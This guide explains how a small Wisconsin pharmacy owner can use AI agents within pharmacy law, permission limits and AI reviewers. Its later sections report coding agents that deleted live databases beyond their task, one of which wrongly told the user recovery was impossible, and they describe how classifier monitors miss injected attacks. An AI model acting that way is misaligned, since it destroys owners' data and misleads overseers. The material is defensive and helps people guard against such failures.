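Pharmacy law determines whether the owner may let an agent refuse an early refill. In the United States, this is mostly state law, and each state has a board that licenses pharmacists and can discipline them. In Wisconsin, for example, the rules reserve some checks for a pharmacist and allow a machine to do one of the others under certain conditions.

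### One prescription from receipt to handover

A doctor leaves a voicemail prescribing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Section 7.02 of the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Pharmacy Practice*, the state's main rules on dispensing, requires a written or computer record of the order that names the pharmacist responsible for the record's accuracy. An agent could transcribe the voicemail, but if it gets the strength wrong, the owner is responsible as the named pharmacist.

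The next step is the clinical review, which the rules call a drug utilization review. Section 7.03 requires a pharmacist to review the patient's record before dispensing and consider, among other things, allergies, the dose, interactions, duplicate medicines and possible misuse. Here the owner should notice that lisinopril and potassium together can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level. She then has to act, for example by phoning the doctor.

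An agent can gather the record and list possible interactions. But the rule requires the pharmacist to review the record itself, so reading only the agent's summary probably isn't enough. The rule makes no exception for refills, so a pharmacist who dispenses 100 prescriptions a day and spends two minutes on each review must spend three hours and twenty minutes a day on work that an agent can't take over.

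Someone then picks the medicine and labels it. Under section 7.07, the final check confirms that the label is correct, the product is correct, and the clinical review is complete. One pharmacist may do all three checks, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's copy of the original rulemaking. The owner can therefore fill a prescription and check it herself, despite the evidence that people are poor at catching their own errors. Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code (2024), however, technicians may not verify products that they prepared themselves.

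The last reserved step is counselling. Section 7.08 requires a pharmacist to advise the patient if the medicine is new to them, if their treatment has changed, if they ask, or if the pharmacist thinks it necessary. The patient can decline. The advice must be spoken when the pharmacist judges that best for the patient, and a leaflet must accompany it.

| Step | What the pharmacist must do | What others could do |
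|---|---|---|
| Receive a spoken order (7.02) | Take responsibility for its accuracy | An agent could transcribe it |
| Clinical review (7.03) | Review the record and resolve any problem | An agent could gather the record and flag interactions |
| Pick and label the medicine | Nothing specific | A technician can do it |
| Check the label and product (7.07) | Do the check, unless an exception applies | A validated technician, or in institutions a validated machine |
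| Counselling (7.08) | Advise the patient | An agent could ask whether the patient has questions |
| Hand over the medicine | Nothing specific | An assistant or a courier can do it |

The rules don't mention AI agents, so they leave open the agent's tasks in the table but don't expressly permit them. Under section 7.62, staff without a licence or registration may not do a pharmacist's or a technician's work. Before they take on any other delegated task, the managing pharmacist has to train them or verify that they are competent. The rules set no similar requirements for software, though an owner could sensibly hold her agents to the same standard.

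### One named person answers for the pharmacy

Pharmacy law already makes one person responsible for a whole operation. A Wisconsin statute, reproduced in the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Agenda* (2026) for its April meeting, makes the managing pharmacist responsible for the pharmacy's professional operations. Illinois and Minnesota call the equivalent person the pharmacist-in-charge. In a chain, the managing pharmacist is usually an employee, but in the example she is also the owner.

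Naming a responsible pharmacist lets the board know whom to hold to account, and the law requires a good deal of that person. Naming one person does not imply that lawmakers consider one person's checking reliable.

A managing pharmacist needs a licence and has to practise at the pharmacy she manages. In Wisconsin, a pharmacist may manage only one community pharmacy, plus one institutional pharmacy such as one in a hospital. Minnesota allows one pharmacy in total, and Michigan allows three. These limits apply to the number of pharmacies, and Wisconsin's practice rules do not limit how many agents one pharmacist may supervise.

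A pharmacist also has to be available. A Wisconsin law enacted in April 2026 applies special rules to a pharmacy that operates without a pharmacist present, which it calls a "remotely supervised pharmacy". The existing rules on remote dispensing forbid it if no pharmacist is available remotely or the patient can't communicate with one. They also require the managing pharmacist to visit at least monthly, while Iowa requires a pharmacist on site for at least 16 hours a month. So if the owner is ill and can't find a colleague to cover for her, even remotely, the pharmacy has to stop dispensing, however well its agents are working. The EU AI Act has no safeguard this strong for when an overseer is absent.

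Wisconsin pharmacies must keep dispensing records for five years after the last refill. The records must identify who was responsible for each part of the final check, which gives an investigator a starting point. In a pharmacy with one pharmacist, the name will nearly always be the same, and the records won't show whether she looked at the prescription or just clicked "approve". She could make them more useful by having the software log how long each review took.

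She also risks discipline. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Order of the Pharmacy Examining Board Adopting Rules*, dated March 2026, lists failing to supervise a subordinate competently as unprofessional conduct, but only if the subordinate holds a credential from the board, which an agent doesn't. Her use of agents is still covered by a broader ground, which applies to practice that departed substantially from the ordinary standard of care and harmed, or could have harmed, a patient. The board could therefore discipline her for a careless approval even if the patient noticed the wrong tablets before taking any.

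Elsewhere, boards may have to work out whether the owner or the pharmacist was at fault, for example when a chain has left a shop short of staff. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), whose members include the state boards, has a decision tree for this, described in its *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation*. It can't help a pharmacist who owns the shop, since she would be responsible for the breach in either role.

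### Limits on hours

Some states try to protect pharmacists from overwork, and the Wisconsin order summarises the rules in neighbouring states. In Illinois, a pharmacy can't require staff to work more than 12 continuous hours a day, and a pharmacist who works at least six hours gets a 30-minute break and a 15-minute break. Minnesota has a similar 12-hour limit and one 30-minute break. If an Illinois pharmacy stays open during the break, it may hand over only prescriptions that have already had their final check. An AI agent that released refills during the break would defeat the purpose of that rule.

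These limits help employees more than owners. They restrict what a pharmacy can *require*, so they may not stop an owner who chooses to work 14 hours. They also limit hours rather than the number of checks. Illinois addresses workload more directly by allowing discipline when a pharmacy employs too few staff or gives pharmacists too little time for their professional duties. An owner who replaced her clerk with agents would risk discipline unless the change left her enough time for the reviews.

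The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board had also considered a section on workplace conditions. According to the board's summary of comments, the state's pharmacists' society objected that the section's wording was overly broad and ambiguous. The adopted order leaves the section out.

### When a machine may do the product check

Wisconsin lets a machine verify the product instead of a pharmacist in some pharmacies. The state began a pilot in October 2016 to give pharmacists more time for patients, not to reduce their numbers, according to the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services. The permanent rule, section 7.55, took effect on 1 January 2021. A package of amendments to the pharmacy rules was still in draft in August 2026, according to a department agenda, and the draft leaves section 7.55 unchanged.

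The machine must be inside a licensed pharmacy and use barcodes or another machine-readable technology. Before it works alone, it must verify at least 2,500 products with at least 99.8 percent accuracy while a pharmacist audits every one. It must pass again after any software upgrade, any replacement of a part that affects accuracy, and any servicing outside the manufacturer's normal maintenance. For five years, the pharmacy must keep records of the tests, the upgrades and the supervising pharmacist's name.

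Even then, a pharmacist has to do the clinical review. The machine may check only medicines that a nurse or other authorised person will give to the patient at an institution, such as on a hospital ward. The owner therefore can't use this exception for patients who take their tablets at home.

The exception for technicians is more useful to her. Under section 7.14, a trained technician may check another technician's work in a community pharmacy after verifying at least 500 products over at least five days with 99.8 percent accuracy. A pharmacist must then audit at least 5 percent of the technician's checks. The patient must also be able to spot a wrong medicine, for example because the label describes the tablets. Under both exceptions, another person can still notice a mistake when the pharmacist no longer does the check. With two registered technicians, the owner could have one prepare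 medicines and the other check them, and spend her time on clinical reviews.

The machine's test is harder to pass by luck because it is longer. Both tests require 99.8 percent accuracy, which allows the machine five mistakes in 2,500 checks and a technician one in 500. If each made four mistakes per 1,000 checks on average, twice the permitted rate, the technician would still pass about 41 percent of the time and the machine about 7 percent.

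However, the accuracy figure doesn't show what share of the wrong products a checker misses. If one product in 500 is wrong, a checker that approves everything makes five mistakes in 2,500 checks and passes with exactly 99.8 percent accuracy. If one in 100 is wrong, the same checker makes 25 mistakes and fails. The rule for machines doesn't require a minimum number of wrong products in the test. That omission probably matters little for a barcode scanner, which compares two codes, but it would matter a lot for an AI agent that tended to agree with whatever it was shown.

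The same test would be hard for the owner to apply to her refill agent. At a minute per item, auditing 2,500 checks would take her nearly 42 hours, and she would have to repeat the audit after every software update, which might come each month. Many of the agent's decisions also have no single correct answer, so she couldn't score them as quickly as a barcode match. She can still adopt the principle that a new version needs checking even if the old one had a good record.

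### What pharmacy regulators say about AI

NABP writes model laws that states can copy. Its *Model Pharmacist Practice Act* (2026), published in August, contains no provision on AI. The act's definition of pharmacy practice refers to "emerging technologies", which is the closest it comes to one.

Two of its general provisions would still affect a pharmacist who uses agents. Section 202 would stop boards from requiring express permission for new technology, as long as no law prohibits it and the pharmacist meets the standard of care. Section 301 would let a pharmacist delegate any task to any "individual" under her supervision who has the necessary education, training and experience. An AI agent isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so section 301 is a weak basis for delegating the clinical review to one. Section 202 is a better basis, but only if using the agent meets the standard of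 care.

The model act, which would apply only in states that adopted it, defines that standard as the care a prudent and reasonable pharmacist with similar training would take in similar circumstances. The standard is flexible, but it gives the owner little guidance while pharmacists have no settled practice for supervising agents. She might argue that no reasonable pharmacist working alone could read every message an agent sends. A board might reply that a reasonable pharmacist would not have let the agent send them. She would learn only after a complaint which view prevailed.

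AI has not been a priority for most boards. In an August 2025 NABP survey, six of the 30 boards that responded named AI as a key concern, while 18 named remote or virtual product verification. Three asked for research and model regulations specific to AI. Twenty-one said that businesses or others had approached them about practices or technology that current rules might not address, and boards may have named the technologies that companies were already asking them to approve. The survey is also more than a year old.

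*Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice*, an interview study from the University of Toronto, gives more detail on how regulators think. In *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice* (2025), 12 pharmacy regulators from Canada and the United States agreed that they have authority over people and not machines. All preferred non-binding guidance to new rules, partly because they doubted that a pharmacy regulator could stand up to the large technology companies. They broadly agreed on seven principles:

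- telling patients when AI is involved
- having a backup for when it fails
- auditing its performance
- assuring its quality
- protecting data
- following the profession's code of ethics
- avoiding dependence on a single supplier

They didn't agree on whether patients should be able to refuse it.

The regulators would hold a pharmacist responsible if she could have overridden the AI and didn't. If the system allowed no override, they saw no basis for stepping in, whatever happened to the patient, and would leave the matter to courts or governments. Taken literally, this position rewards a pharmacy for removing the human check, especially on tasks that no rule reserves for pharmacists. Clinical review is a reserved task in Wisconsin, so a pharmacist there who let an agent do it with no chance to override would break section 7.03. The study was exploratory and its 12 participants weren't a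 representative sample, so other regulators may take a stricter view.

### Which of the four agents may act unreviewed

The case for letting an agent act on its own is strongest for ordering. Wisconsin's practice rules don't reserve buying stock for a pharmacist, and a wrongly ordered medicine must still pass the clinical review and the final check before it reaches a patient. She can let the agent order ordinary medicines within a spending limit. She should place orders for the most tightly controlled drugs, such as strong opioids, herself, because federal rules govern those orders.

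Pharmacy law doesn't reserve insurance claims for the pharmacist either. The claims agent can file routine claims without her approval once the prescription has passed its final check, but she should still look over the day's claims.

The refill agent may prepare work but should never release a medicine. It can match the request to the patient, count the remaining refills, work out when the next one is due and queue everything for the owner. Section 7.03 requires a clinical review before dispensing, and a refused refill isn't dispensed, so an agent that refuses one may not break the letter of the section. But deciding whether a patient has a good reason to want her antidepressant ten days early means judging reasonable use and possible misuse, which the section leaves to the pharmacist. The owner should answer that patient herself. The agent can safely tell someone that no refills remain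 and offer to pass the request on.

The message agent needs the most careful division of work between it and the pharmacist. It can give opening hours and, once the record shows a completed final check, tell a patient that a prescription is ready. A question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" is probably a request for counselling, which a pharmacist has to provide, so the agent should only draft a reply.

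The pharmacist needs to see some messages even when the patient asks nothing. Section 7.11 makes the pharmacist responsible for trying to find out and record allergies and other reactions that patients report. If a patient texts that amoxicillin gave her a rash, and the agent replies "Sorry to hear that" and closes the conversation, the reaction never reaches her record. The next time a doctor prescribes a penicillin, the owner could do a careful clinical review and still not know about it. The agent should therefore pass on any mention of a reaction, a new illness or another medicine, even if it also replies to the patient.

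## Limits on what an agent can do

A pharmacy owner can tell her refill agent never to release a medicine, but the agent might not follow the instruction. If the agent's login doesn't have permission to mark prescriptions as released, the agent can't release one, even while she is busy with a customer. A firm should likewise block any tool it doesn't want an agent to use. In *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises firms to prefer limits like these to written instructions.

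### Read-only access, drafts and separate logins

An agent with read-only access can look at records but can't change or delete them. The ordering agent needs to see stock counts but not edit them, so a read-only login to the stock database is enough. The agent can still misread a record, and it can leak what it reads if it also has an email account. If the pharmacy's software has no read-only setting, the software may be able to export a nightly file for the agent to read instead.

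A pharmacy owner can let the message agent write drafts but not send them. When the agent writes a reply about a dose, it saves the draft to a queue and moves on to the next patient, and the owner reads the queue when she has time. A draft with the wrong dose can't go out unless she sends it, but she may send one if she stops reading the drafts. She should test this limit by having the agent try to send a message to her own phone, because some email services bundle permission to write drafts with permission to send them.

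The owner needs a separate login for each agent to see which one did what. Separate logins also let her shut out one agent without stopping the other three. But a login limits an agent only if the agent can't find a more powerful one. An agent on her own computer may be able to use the passwords saved in her browser, so it should run on a different machine, or at least under a different user account. IMDA similarly tells firms to keep OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, off work and personal devices that hold sensitive data. Separate logins don't prevent an agent from misusing the access it is supposed to have.

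### The arithmetic of a spending cap

A spending cap blocks any payment that would take an agent's total above a set amount in a set period. It also puts a ceiling on what the owner can lose:

largest loss = cap per day × days until someone notices

If an owner caps an agent's spending at €200 a day and checks it weekly, the agent can spend up to €1,400 between checks. The figure is €200 if she checks daily and €6,000 if she checks every 30 days. But if the cap resets at midnight and she checks at noon every Monday, the agent could spend €1,600, because the period between checks includes parts of eight calendar days. A cap on each payment gives much weaker protection, because an agent limited to €200 per order can still place fifty orders.

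A daily spending cap of €200 is realistic for shop supplies but too low for medicines. A pharmacy that spends €1 million a year on stock buys about €20,000 worth a week. A daily cap of €6,000 would leave room for a busy day but let the agent spend €42,000 in a week. Adding a weekly cap of €22,000 would cut that maximum nearly in half.

The owner could also set a new cap for each job. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong technology company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a cap equal to base salaries plus a margin. If the pharmacist expects Monday's order to cost €3,000, she could allow €3,300 for it and nothing more until the next order.

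A spending cap does not stop mistakes that cost less than the cap, such as the 144 bottles of metformin. It also limits only spending, so it does not prevent a deleted record or a wrong dose.

A cap can limit messages as well as spending. The message agent answers about 40 patients a day, so a cap of 60 would rarely stop it from replying to someone. If the agent started sending people the wrong information and she noticed a week later, it would have reached at most 420 patients. That is below 500, the number at which HIPAA requires her to notify HHS at the same time as the patients.

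### Approved payees and delays

An approved payee list limits an agent to paying accounts that the owner has entered. It would have blocked payment of the fake inhaler invoice, as long as the agent couldn't edit the list. The list has to contain account numbers as well as names, because the agent kept the wholesaler's name and changed the account number. It won't stop an agent from paying a real supplier twice, and a con artist may still persuade the owner to add an account. Messages can be restricted in the same way by letting the agent reply only to the phone number in the patient's record.

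A delay holds a payment or message for a set time so that she can cancel it. It needs to be longer than the longest time she goes without checking the queue. If she checks at 1 p.m. and 6 p.m., the longest gap on working days is the 19 hours overnight, so a payment that enters the queue at 6:05 p.m. with a two-hour delay will go out before she sees it. If she also takes Sundays off, the gap from Saturday evening to Monday lunchtime is 43 hours. A two-day delay is therefore sensible for supplier payments, but far too long for a reply to a patient's question about side effects.

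She also has to decide what happens when she is ill and nobody checks the queue. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. At the pharmacy, large payments would then lapse after the delay unless she had confirmed that she was at work.

### Three deleted databases

In three well-documented cases, a coding agent deleted live data because it had more access than its task required.

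In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent was doing development work but had access to the live data, and the freeze was only an instruction. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to The Stack. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion.

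Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on 26 February 2026. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, that he was using Claude Code to set up a second website. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud hosting and keeps a file listing what it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing hosting.

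Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. But when he copied the old file across, the agent loaded it and proposed deleting everything Terraform managed, because that would be "cleaner and simpler". He thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command removed two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, his hosting company, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

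Grigorev had a chance to stop the command, so this was also a failure of human review. Separate hosting for the new website, with credentials that worked only there, would have kept the course platform out of the agent's reach. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes a coding agent that ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. The agent used a digital key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live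 data.

The agent's rules prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless requested. Git manages code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting storage volumes. A written rule can have a gap like this even when an agent follows it exactly, but a key that worked only in the test environment would have blocked the deletion.

The regular backups were in the same volume and were lost with it, so Crane first restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data.

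Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a key's access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a busy owner who took the easiest option got a key with access to everything.

Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website, but software could delete a volume at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the delay didn't cover deletions by software. Railway has since extended it to them. When a supplier promises the pharmacist a delay or a confirmation step, she should ask whether it also applies to agents.

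These cases mostly rest on the accounts of the people involved, and they can't show how often agents delete live data. All three customers got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane depended on their hosting companies to recover it.

### Backups the agent can't reach

A backup is safe from an agent only if the agent can't get any login or key that could delete it. The pharmacy could send a nightly copy to a second storage company, under an account that the owner never opens on a computer an agent uses. That company would hold patient information, so under HIPAA the owner would need a business associate contract with it.

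If the pharmacy dispenses 100 prescriptions a day and loses its database just before the nightly copy, staff will have to re-enter about 100 prescriptions. Damage that goes unnoticed is harder to repair. If an agent wrongly deletes a patient's penicillin allergy and the owner notices six weeks later, last night's copy will contain the same mistake, so she needs to keep some older copies too. Backups also can't recall a message that has been sent or undo a leak.

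A pharmacist also needs to know that her backup works. Grigorev's system now automatically restores a copy of his database every night and runs a simple query on it. She is unlikely to build that, but she could pay a technician to restore a copy every three months and then look up ten prescriptions in it. If her software supplier keeps the records, she should ask who can delete the backups and how long it takes to restore one.

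The times below are rough estimates for a pharmacy whose bank and software already offer these settings.

| Limit | Time to set up | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 30 minutes | None for tasks that only need reading |
| Drafts the agent can't send | 30 minutes | Time to read and send each draft |
| Separate logins | 2 hours | A fee per user for some software |
| Spending caps | 15 minutes | An occasional blocked order |
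| Approved payees | 1 hour | A few minutes for each new supplier |
| Delays | 15 minutes | Slower payments and replies |
| Separate backups | 4 hours, probably with a technician | Storage fees and restore tests |

The total is about eight and a half hours. If the owner has time for only part of it, she should start with the backups and the drafts, because lost records and wrong doses are the hardest mistakes to fix.

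### How limits erode

People often loosen limits after setting them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again", and that 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

As of June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also created a permanent rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as allowing anything that runs through the programming language Python. Someone might add that rule to avoid a few clicks, but a Python program can also delete files.

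These figures describe software developers, some of whom may work on isolated copies where a mistake does little harm. The 62 percent also includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. So the data don't show how many pharmacists would do the same, but they suggest that a limit won't last if it keeps interrupting people. A payee list is more likely to last than an approval prompt, because it interrupts the owner only when she has a new supplier.

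Access can also grow gradually. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The firm checks the agent's permissions only on the first day. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

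The pharmacy's ordering agent could end up in the same position through small changes. The owner might raise its spending cap for the flu season and forget to lower it, then give it access to her email to find one missing invoice. She can guard against this by giving every temporary permission an end date and reading a one-page list of permissions each month. She should set spending caps at the bank, because those in the agent's own settings are too easy to change in a hurry.

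### Official guidance on permissions

Most official advice on agents starts from least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, found this principle in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China. They call it one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus but note that it is not yet an enforceable regulation. For patient records, HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule already requires something similar.

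The guidance differs more on sensitive work. In advice published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026), the six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA instead asks each organisation to assess the risks, set limits and decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. Its examples include a payroll agent and one that drafts reports on private bank clients' wealth.

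Read strictly, the six agencies' advice would let the pharmacist keep only the ordering agent, because the other three handle patient information. IMDA's approach would let her keep all four, but it relies on her to judge the remaining risk, which is hard without training. A reasonable compromise is to follow the stricter advice for anything an agent does by itself. The refill agent could then prepare work from patients' records but would have no way to release a medicine or send a record outside the pharmacy.

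Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives simpler advice. Greenberg reports that it tells organisations to start small, limit an agent's scope, avoid long-lived credentials and plan for failure. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the interim guidance, which followed several recent incidents, also covers being able to halt an agent quickly.

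Most of this guidance is not aimed mainly at very small firms. The six agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry. New Zealand and Australia have a guide for small businesses, but NCSC-NZ (2026) describes it as covering applications such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot and does not mention agents.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | Can the owner follow it? |
|---|---|---|
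| Give each agent only the access it needs | All of them | Mostly, if her software offers narrow permissions |
| Give each agent its own identity | IMDA, the six agencies | Yes, with separate logins, though the cryptographic versions need a specialist |
| Avoid long-lived credentials | NCSC, the six agencies | Partly, by replacing keys every few months |
| Try forbidden actions before using the agent | IMDA | Yes, with a made-up patient |
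| Require human approval for deleting important records | IMDA, the six agencies | Yes, if the software can enforce it |
| Monitor agents continuously and run simulated attacks | IMDA, the six agencies | No, she would have to rely on the supplier |

The owner of a small firm can follow much of the advice on permissions, but only if her suppliers have built the settings she needs. Before buying an agent, she should ask to see how to make its login read-only, stop it from sending messages, and cancel its access. If the salesperson can't show her, she will probably struggle to do it alone.

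## Using a second AI as the reviewer

Somebody still has to judge the actions that the owner's limits allow. The owner can give part of that job to an AI reviewer, a second AI system that checks an agent's actions or output. Some AI reviewers block actions before they run, and others read finished work.

### A classifier that blocks actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier allows or blocks actions in place of the user. In an early version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the user's current project. The classifier checks everything else, including typed commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

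The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate scanner looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

A quick check comes first and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4 percent. At 120 requests a day, the pharmacy would get about ten false alarms a day from the quick check alone, or one every two days from the full process.

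After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

This design would probably have missed the metformin mistake. The classifier would have received the owner's instruction to restock within $4,000 and the command entering 12 in the order form, but not the catalogue page showing that the wholesaler sells bottles by the case, because that page is a tool result.

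By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The HIPAA configuration still starts with manual approval, so an American pharmacy that uses it will see approval prompts at first.

### A model that reads finished work

The owner can give a reviewer of finished work much more information, such as the completed order, the catalogue page and the stock count. The reviewer returns a verdict with reasons. The owner decides beforehand whether rejected work goes back to the agent or into her own queue.

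Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this kind of reviewer on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. Each reviewer received the original problem report and the changed code, but not the writing agent's messages, and could run its own tests. All 90 changes had passed an ordinary set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

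| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Even the best setting let through nearly half of the wrong changes. These were hard cases, and for 32 of the 55, the problem report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the misses are debatable. False alarms were less common, at 27 in 315 reviews of correct changes. Cost is unlikely to deter the owner, since at these prices 100 reviews a day would cost less than $9 with Opus and about 50 cents with Haiku.

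A reviewer can also damage good work if its comments lead to changes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared programs before and after review. When Claude reviewed programs by OpenAI's Codex, 26 failing programs started to work and 5 working ones broke. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, 3 started to work and 13 broke, which was significantly worse than no review. The pharmacy's reviewer should therefore report a suspected wrong dose without changing it.

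Some false alarms come from gaps in the reviewer's own training. Song attributed 9.4 percent of the false alarms from cross-model review to such gaps, based on a rough keyword search. Most of these flagged a real feature or tool as non-existent. A reviewer might similarly reject a medicine released after its training ended. The owner can't save much time by reading only the serious warnings, because Song's reviewers marked 70.0 percent of real errors and 54.7 percent of false alarms as major or critical.

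### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Besides its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model score each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

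These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may not flag both kinds equally often. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 12 in each group involve serious harm. If the system flags 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions of each kind, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

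Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. But auto mode sessions may have contained more actions, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode. If the grading model misses some of the same harms as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is. Having people grade a sample would have helped.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a more controlled test. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

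Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. That total includes the attacks Apollo had shared, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in material agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average with the permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer. This drop is better evidence that an AI reviewer can help.

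The classifier did worst in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. These actions resemble an office agent's mistakes more closely than the synthetic attacks do, because the agent was trying to help.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

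A second AI adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent by chance. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

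Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI reviewer at the pharmacy could likewise approve a wrong billing code because it would have chosen the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

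similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two very accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues measure similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. If two models agree on 80 percent of questions and chance alone would give 60 percent, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other. When nine models marked the answers of others, they gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked.

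Studies from 2026 measured something closer to the correlation in the joint-miss formula than the figures above. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify sentences and recorded which items each got wrong. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.44, so using a model from a different family helped only slightly. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall average to 0.46.

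The number of independent reviewers that a group is worth follows from the average correlation:

independent reviewers = number of reviewers / (1 + (number of reviewers − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli's nine models were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes by the same measure. The owner therefore shouldn't pay for a large panel of AI reviewers.

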